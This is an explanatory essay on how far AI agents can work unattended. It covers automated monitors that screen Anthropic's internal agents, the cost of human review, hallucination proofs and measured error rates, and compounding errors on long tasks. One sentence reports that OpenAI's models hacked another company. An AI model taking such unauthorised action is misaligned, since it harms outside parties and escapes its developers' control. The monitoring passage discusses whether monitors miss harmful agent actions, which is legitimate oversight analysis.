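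Anthropic uses automatic checks on its agents' actions as well as their code. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program examines every action before it takes effect. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Another program checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a person.

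No group of employees could read that much, so the realistic alternative to automatic checks is to run fewer agents. However, the figures don't show how well the monitors work. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the monitors miss much of what they do.

Customers are starting to work this way too. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026, Anthropic began switching Claude Code subscribers to an "auto mode" in which a program approves most actions. Previously, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user chose otherwise.

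### What review costs

The faster a model works, the larger the share of total time that human review takes up. Suppose an engineer spends six hours writing a program and two hours reviewing it. If a model writes the program in minutes, the work still takes about two hours, so it is at most four times faster. If the engineer needs eight hours to understand code that someone else wrote, the model saves no time. The part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark report that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic for this reason.

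Emanuel makes the stronger claim that review can make the results worse. A reviewer corrects some of a model's errors but also overrules some of its right answers. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrules. Accuracy after review is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is larger than af.

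Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the errors and spoils 2% of the right answers. For every 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Model's accuracy | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

The reviewer who removes about a third of the weakest model's errors increases the strongest model's errors twentyfold. To reduce errors overall when a model is 99.9% accurate, this reviewer would have to change fewer than one in 2,000 correct answers to wrong ones.

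The calculation assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way whatever the model's accuracy. People who learn that a model is almost always right may overrule it less often. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although preventing one fatal overdose could be worth twenty unnecessary blood tests. So whether review makes things worse depends on how real reviewers behave. Emanuel and his co-authors cite an analysis of 106 experiments to support their view.

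Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Topol draw a more limited conclusion. They observe that radiologists sometimes ignore correct suggestions from AI and sometimes accept wrong ones. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. In an earlier opinion piece, quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), he and Topol warned that giving doctors AI tools does not automatically improve care.

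Rajpurkar and Topol propose dividing the work between radiologists and AI instead of having both do the same task together. In one arrangement, AI prepares a patient's history and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist starts and AI drafts the report. A third, case allocation, is the most relevant here. AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest. For example, AI might clear normal scans and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to test these arrangements in clinics first, and they reject complete automation.

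### How much work companies already delegate

Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Merging code means adding it to the shared version of a program. The figure is the share of lines merged for production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, but it includes scripts and experimental code. An older figure comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of his company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

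These numbers measure who wrote the code, and a company could have a model write all of its code while engineers still read every line. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for faults before it merges, and engineers direct and review Claude's work. Human review is a bottleneck, which shows that people still do it. StrongDM's software factory forbids human review, yet its figures would look similar to Anthropic's if it published them.

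The number of lines is also a poor measure of their value. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the top three levels:

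| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of the work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general instruction | Supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing | None |

The share at AL4 was below 1% in February. Headlines that say Claude is "leading" a quarter of Anthropic's research are accurate, but a person supervises that work.

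IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude examined how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is a weakness, especially since a high score is good publicity for Anthropic. The index also doesn't measure how carefully people supervise the work or how many mistakes they find.

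### Autonomy within set limits

Most of these proposals fall well short of full autonomy. They would let a model finish certain kinds of work alone, but people would decide in advance which kinds, what the model may access and when it must stop. Rajpurkar and Topol's case allocation is one example. Even in the software factory, people decide what to build. Emanuel and his co-authors predict that by 2030 autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows, not all.

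AI still has to be reliable when its autonomy is limited, because somebody or something has to apply the limits. If AI decides which scans are normal, no radiologist sees a tumour that it wrongly clears. The arrangement therefore depends on the AI distinguishing scans it reads correctly from scans it misreads. Random audits of cleared scans would help hospitals find out how often it wrongly clears one. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend audits and access limits, so they may disagree with supporters of limited autonomy more about timing than about method.

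Axios reports that Emanuel has also joined Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter in calling for a regulator to license autonomous medical AI, in a similar way to doctors. Wachter supports licensing even though he expects the best care to come from doctors with AI, and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class", a view that the JAMA essay criticises.

Such a system would need new rules. Insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and existing regulation and liability law assume that a person is supervising, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The US Food and Drug Administration has started to consider assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed.

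### Rapid progress and calls to slow down

Some people who expect the fastest progress in AI also want to slow it down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would manage this themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. By then, OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked another company.

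These views are compatible because a model can be good enough for one job before anyone knows how to control much stronger models. A coding agent that fixes a bug in an isolated environment can do only limited damage, and people can undo its work. But Favaro and Clark worry that as models design their own successors, rare flaws in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to carry this process through safely, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Someone who expects rapid progress has more reason to worry about this than someone who expects progress to stall.

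A developer can want a slowdown and keep developing models in the meantime without contradicting itself, though this position is commercially convenient. Favaro and Clark argue that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

Verification requires measurements that laboratories can compare. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lower scores are better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that Altman hopes the field can agree on common limits. Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but notes that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that companies divide text into tokens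 differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

Outside evaluators could examine much more than one number. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR's assessment shows a limit of this approach. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal, but readers cannot check the missing evidence.

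## Whether false answers can be eliminated, and how common they are

Computer scientists have proved both that LLMs must sometimes give false answers and that developers can make those answers as rare as they like. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and measure different things. Neither result gives the error rate of a real model, which only tests can establish.

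### A proof that every model is wrong somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) avoid having to define truth by working in a simplified world where every input has exactly one correct output. In this world, a model hallucinates if, however long its developers train it, it still gets at least one input wrong.

The proof starts with any collection of models that a program could list one after another. All existing LLMs belong to such a collection. It then has four steps:

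1. List the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
2. List every possible input, and make a table of what each model outputs for each input.
3. Go down the diagonal of the table, from the first model's output for the first input to the second model's output for the second input, and so on. For each of these inputs, define the correct output as something different from the one on the diagonal.
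4. The first model is then wrong about the first input, the second model about the second input, and so on through the whole list.

With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

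One error per model would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the result to show that each model makes infinitely many errors. For example, they define the correct output for the hundredth input as something that none of the first hundred models produces for that input. The hundredth model is therefore wrong about that input and every later one.

The result also extends to any computable model, meaning one whose output a computer could calculate with enough time and memory. No program can list all such models, so the proof takes them one at a time and constructs, for each, a hypothetical set of correct answers that the model fails to match. The proof does not show that these answers are the correct ones in the real world. A computer could also calculate each constructed set, so some other model would get every answer in it right.

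Xu and colleagues reply that the simplified world is part of the real one, so the result applies there too. Their argument is easier to see with problems that take too long to compute. Suppose a user asks for every string of n letters using only A and B. There are eight strings of three letters but more than a trillion of 40. The time an LLM spends on an answer grows much more slowly than the list does, so it cannot finish the list for large n, even with more training.

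### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not establish how often a model errs in use, or on which questions, since a model could make infinitely many errors on inputs that nobody will ever type. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof also does not explain errors on problems within a model's abilities, such as giving a wrong date of birth.

As Xu and colleagues point out, the proof allows a model to avoid hallucinating by never answering. But if the model answers a question that was not in its training data, that answer is wrong in some possible world.

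They also say their general theorem does not apply to models that can look things up, because a database can supply correct answers that the training examples did not contain. This exemption depends on what the database contains. An LLM with a fixed database is still a computer program, so the same construction would produce a world in which the combined system is wrong.

The argument applies to any computer program that answers questions, including payroll software, but few employers conclude that a person must check every payslip. Yet *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes the theorem to reinforce the "indispensable role" of external aids and direct human intervention. Xu and colleagues themselves conclude that LLMs should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, but human control is only one item on their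 list, along with databases, programmed limits on outputs, and rules about which tasks to keep away from LLMs. Because the theorem does not give an error rate, it cannot determine which of these a particular job needs.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept Xu and colleagues' impossibility proof and strengthen it by showing that there is a single set of correct answers that no computable model can fully match. But they think the question should be how likely a user is to enter an input that the model gets wrong, rather than whether such inputs exist.

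Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on forever. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and the rest wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but a user would encounter one only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of a false answer as close to zero as developers like, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof makes three assumptions that the impossibility proof does not need:

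- The questions in the training data are independent random samples from the same source as users' questions.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There is enough training data. (To work out in advance how much is enough, developers also need to know something about the length of users' questions.)

The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores an answer for each question in its training data and returns a blank for any other. With enough data, the stored questions include almost every question users will ask.

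However, the amount of data could be enormous. The 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and a program that memorises cannot use what it has stored about one string to answer another. Suzuki and colleagues show that without further assumptions, no other method would need much less data in the worst case. They do not recommend memorisation in practice. Real language has patterns, and a model that learns them can work with far less data.

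Suzuki and colleagues' result shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain why a model often makes mistakes. They blame the data or the training method for hallucinations that are frequent enough to cause trouble. Their result does not show that developers can build a nearly error-free model at a realistic cost.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy in real work. Marcus's objection about unfamiliar cases applies here, because a company creates such cases whenever it changes its refund policy. Suzuki and colleagues also accept that whether people can ignore very rare errors depends on the field. They compare hallucinations with errors in data compression, where engineers tolerate a tiny chance of losing information. A hospital might not accept the same chance of a fatal overdose.

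### Why training produces false answers

Neither proof explains why an LLM might invent someone's birthday but hardly ever misspell a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on how developers train LLMs. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells access to LLMs. The peer-reviewed version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment.

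In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict text. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and ideally it also teaches the model to avoid false statements.

For the first stage, Kalai and colleagues show that generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are errors chosen at random. A base model can take this test without extra training. If it assigns a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The relationship is roughly:

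share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of test statements misclassified

The exact formula subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. The first is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. The second measures miscalibration in the probabilities that the network assigns to pieces of text, not in the confidence it states to a user. Pretraining tends to keep this miscalibration small, because a badly miscalibrated network could predict its training text better simply by rescaling its probabilities.

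If a person's birthday does not appear in the training data, a base model might assign a probability of 1/365 to each of the 365 possible statements about it, of which one is true and 364 are false. This probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so all 365 statements count as errors. The only mistake is the true statement, but it makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

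Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model that has learned them can easily tell "greetings" from "greatings", so the formula does not imply that it must make spelling mistakes.

The explanation does not depend on a model writing one token at a time, which LeCun blames for accumulating errors. A system that produced whole paragraphs at once would have the same limit if its developers trained it to match the probabilities of text. Kalai and colleagues observe that people also speak one word at a time.

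### Facts that appear once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often questions will be about facts missing from the training data, even though nobody can list all those facts. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notes is then about 20%.

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, the exact minimum is just under 19% with a billion training examples but only about 8% with a million, because the formula includes a larger allowance for chance variation when there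 is less data. These limits hold with at least 99% probability if the facts follow no pattern and each can be written in only one way.

LLMs rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits the theory because capitals appear many times in the training data. But they are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which fits less well because authors publicise their work in many places, so most references should appear more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store such information and that a database of titles would be more reliable.

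Better models can fix some errors of this second type. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. LLMs process tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, did not include users' questions or the option of saying "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), it counted a statement as a fact only if the statement belonged to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper instead starts by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, and it counts "I don't know" as valid.

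This change matters for the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, which Kalai and colleagues accept only for base models. Someone could easily build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most work. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the research, lists inevitability as a misconception for the same reason. It adds that a model can recognise its limits without having learned much. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

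The practical difficulty is getting a model to decline the right questions.

### Why models guess

Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point, while one that declines has no chance, so guessing always gives the best expected score. Kalai and colleagues think this scoring is a major reason false answers survive post-training, because developers use test scores to choose their data, training methods and final models. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

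OpenAI uses SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. Its older o4-mini model was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, answering 24% of the questions correctly compared with 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and declined to answer 52%.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. Let t be the confidence above which it should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

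p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A model that is 90% likely to be right then gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even on average, and at 60% it loses an average of 0.6 points, so it should decline. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

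With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would have averaged −2.01 points per question on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, although nobody had told them about a penalty.

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it could do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually matters less than overstating how many people a lift can carry. But users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to respond well to stated penalties and still misjudge the stakes when the user doesn't mention them.

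### Measured rates of error and abstention

The 2026 paper tested four leading models from 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It reports each model's accuracy and its score with a 1-point penalty for each error. The difference between the two is the error rate, and the remaining questions are those the model declined to answer. The last two columns are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

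| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

A "hallucination rate" can refer to any of the three measures of wrong answers, which rank the models differently. Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers overall, but it almost always guessed when it did not know an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more often, yet nearly half of the answers it gave were wrong. That share matters most to someone who reads only the answers. The last column shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have declined.

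The choice of measure also explains a hallucination rate of nearly 90% reported for a 2026 model. The commentary site Live in the Future relays this result for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. The model also answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest score at the time. Both figures can be right only if the hallucination rate is a share of the 43% of questions that the model did not get right. On that reading, it gave wrong answers to slightly under 39% of all questions and declined to answer at least 4%. The site calls such results "structurally inevitable" and credits Kalai and colleagues with the explanation, but they attribute hallucination to training and incentives that developers can change.

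None of these figures shows how often a model is wrong in everyday use. The SimpleQA questions are often obscure, such as in which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. An organisation that uses a model to summarise its own documents, or to act as an agent, would need to measure the model's errors on those tasks.

### Getting models to decline

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on the same four models. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the model declines. Using the same calculation as before, the results were:

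| Model with the consistency check | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest score on an ordinary test would leave it out.

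Suppose an organisation used Gemini 3 Pro with this check and sent each declined question to a person. Out of 1,000 questions like those in SimpleQA, the person would handle about 300. Users would receive about 700 unreviewed answers, of which 90 would be false, compared with about 280 false answers without the check. The check makes it much more effective to have people handle only the declined questions, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as giving the same wrong date twice.

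The researchers then added the scoring rules to each question. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, which suggests that they can take stated penalties into account. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They answered too many questions on which they were less than 75% or 90% likely, respectively, to be right.

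By declining to answer, a model also misses some questions it could have got right. When Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed to make its best guess every time, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Assuming it then answered every question, it got roughly a quarter of the previously declined ones right, so in most cases it had been right to decline.

### What search can fix

SimpleQA is mainly useful for testing what a model can recall. OpenAI measured its models without web browsing in *Introducing SimpleQA*. Error rates from such tests may be much higher than those of a product that looks up each answer. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, and OpenAI says some models reach nearly 100% accuracy on simple tests such as SimpleQA.

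Search helps most when the answer is available but the model cannot recall it. It may not help a model count letters or add up figures correctly. It also cannot find a birthday that nobody has published, and ordinary scoring still rewards the model for guessing one. An organisation that relies on search therefore needs to test the model on questions with no available answer as well as on those it can look up.

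## Whether small errors add up over long tasks

A model that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still be likely to fail at a long task, because each step is another chance to go wrong. How quickly the risk grows depends on how errors relate to one another and whether anything corrects them in time.

### The simplest model

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ. If p is 99%, the model completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

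LeCun bases his argument about drifting text on this formula, but it also has a more encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find H, the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 | 0 |
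| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. But the last column shows that a model that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps can complete tasks of only about 100 steps if the work allows one failure in 100 tasks.

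Under the same formula, an agent that corrects most of its mistakes is much more likely to finish a long task. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%.

### What happens to accuracy as a task goes on

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

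In one test, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a series of mistakes with another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost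 almost no accuracy over a long correct history, but a history of errors still made them less accurate.

Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to make further mistakes after its first one. For example, an agent that misfiles one invoice may go on to misfile the next ten. This matters for work that could survive one mistake. It does not reduce the chance of a flawless run, since it begins only after the first mistake.

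However, self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: these versions had extra training that rewarded correct results, and they don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Self-conditioning is therefore avoidable in models that write one token at a time.

Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. The researchers measured the most words a model could add up at once with at least 80% success. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, could handle no more than six, while its reasoning counterpart R1 handled over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, the last three results correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step, so a few hundredths of a percentage point can make a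 large difference to how many words a model can handle. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

Adding numbers is much simpler and more uniform than most work. A real task may have several correct plans, its steps may vary widely in difficulty, and an agent may be able to undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world work.

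### Measuring tasks in human time

Most real tasks do not divide into a fixed number of steps. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon. METR uses 228 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering. Software engineers typically attempted each task about four times, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts to set the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it could not get a valid time this way and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts the tasks, usually several times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is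 the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long.

A model with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, however long the model itself takes, so the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for two days. METR uses a 50% success rate because that level is the easiest to estimate, though it knows that much useful work requires a higher one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) compares METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes,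 but its 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. They do not involve working with other agents, they place few limits on resources, and software can score them all. Automatic scoring favours models because developers can most easily train them on tasks that software can score. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, so progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

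### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. In his model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it hasn't failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same, where minutes measure how long a person would need for the work. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The formula is again pⁿ, with n counting minutes instead of steps.

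If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be about 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The constant-rate model fit people less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so the model predicts success at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the figures might mix people of different abilities.

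He changed his mind in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that Hamilton's estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concludes that agents probably do not have a half-life after all.

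A falling hazard rate sounds like good news for unattended work, but it cuts both ways. For a given 50% horizon, it means more successes on longer tasks and more failures on shorter ones. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have these other horizons:

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
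| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 20% | 37 hours | 65 hours |

The 50-second figure is very sensitive to k. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's estimates of k for the leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. With a k of 0.9, the 99% horizon would be about 9 minutes. METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, which fits its data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, which here would be roughly 17 minutes. The curves nearly agree around 50%, where there is plenty of data, but differ greatly near 99%, where there is little. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but thinks the data cannot settle which curve is right.

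An organisation that can tolerate only one failure in 100 tasks therefore cannot use a published time horizon to decide which tasks to hand over to a model. It has to run the model many times on its own short tasks.

Under either curve, high reliability arrives later than the headline figure suggests. With a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about two years after the 50% horizon did. With the Weibull curve, the gap would be nearly three and a half years. Both estimates assume that horizons keep doubling every four months, the rate Favaro and Clark report, and that the ratios in the table stay the same. Errors that add up would therefore delay unattended work on long tasks, but not rule it out.

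### Studies that find faster decay

Several studies from 2026 appear to contradict Hamilton, because they find that agents get worse as a task continues. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks ranged from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. The researchers conclude that success falls faster than pⁿ, and they give two examples:

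- Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. They treat a long task as roughly four times a short one, so pⁿ predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%. It completed 22%.
- Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks. For medium tasks, which they treat as twice as long, pⁿ predicts 29%. It completed 12%.

These are among the weaker models in the study. The same calculation predicts that DeepSeek V3 would complete about 74% of long tasks, but it completed 85%. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The results therefore do not support a general rule that success falls faster than pⁿ.

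The results also depend on how one measures length and on the type of work. The long tasks take people at least 30 minutes, at least six times as long as the short ones. If n is six instead of four, all ten models do better than the formula predicts. In software engineering, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71, partly because some documents that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight actions from an agent.

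In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) controlled the number of steps directly. In one task, an agent follows a hidden chain in which each link reveals only the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. If success had followed pⁿ, with the same chance p of success at each of n links, the 67% rate at eight links would have fallen to about 45% at sixteen.

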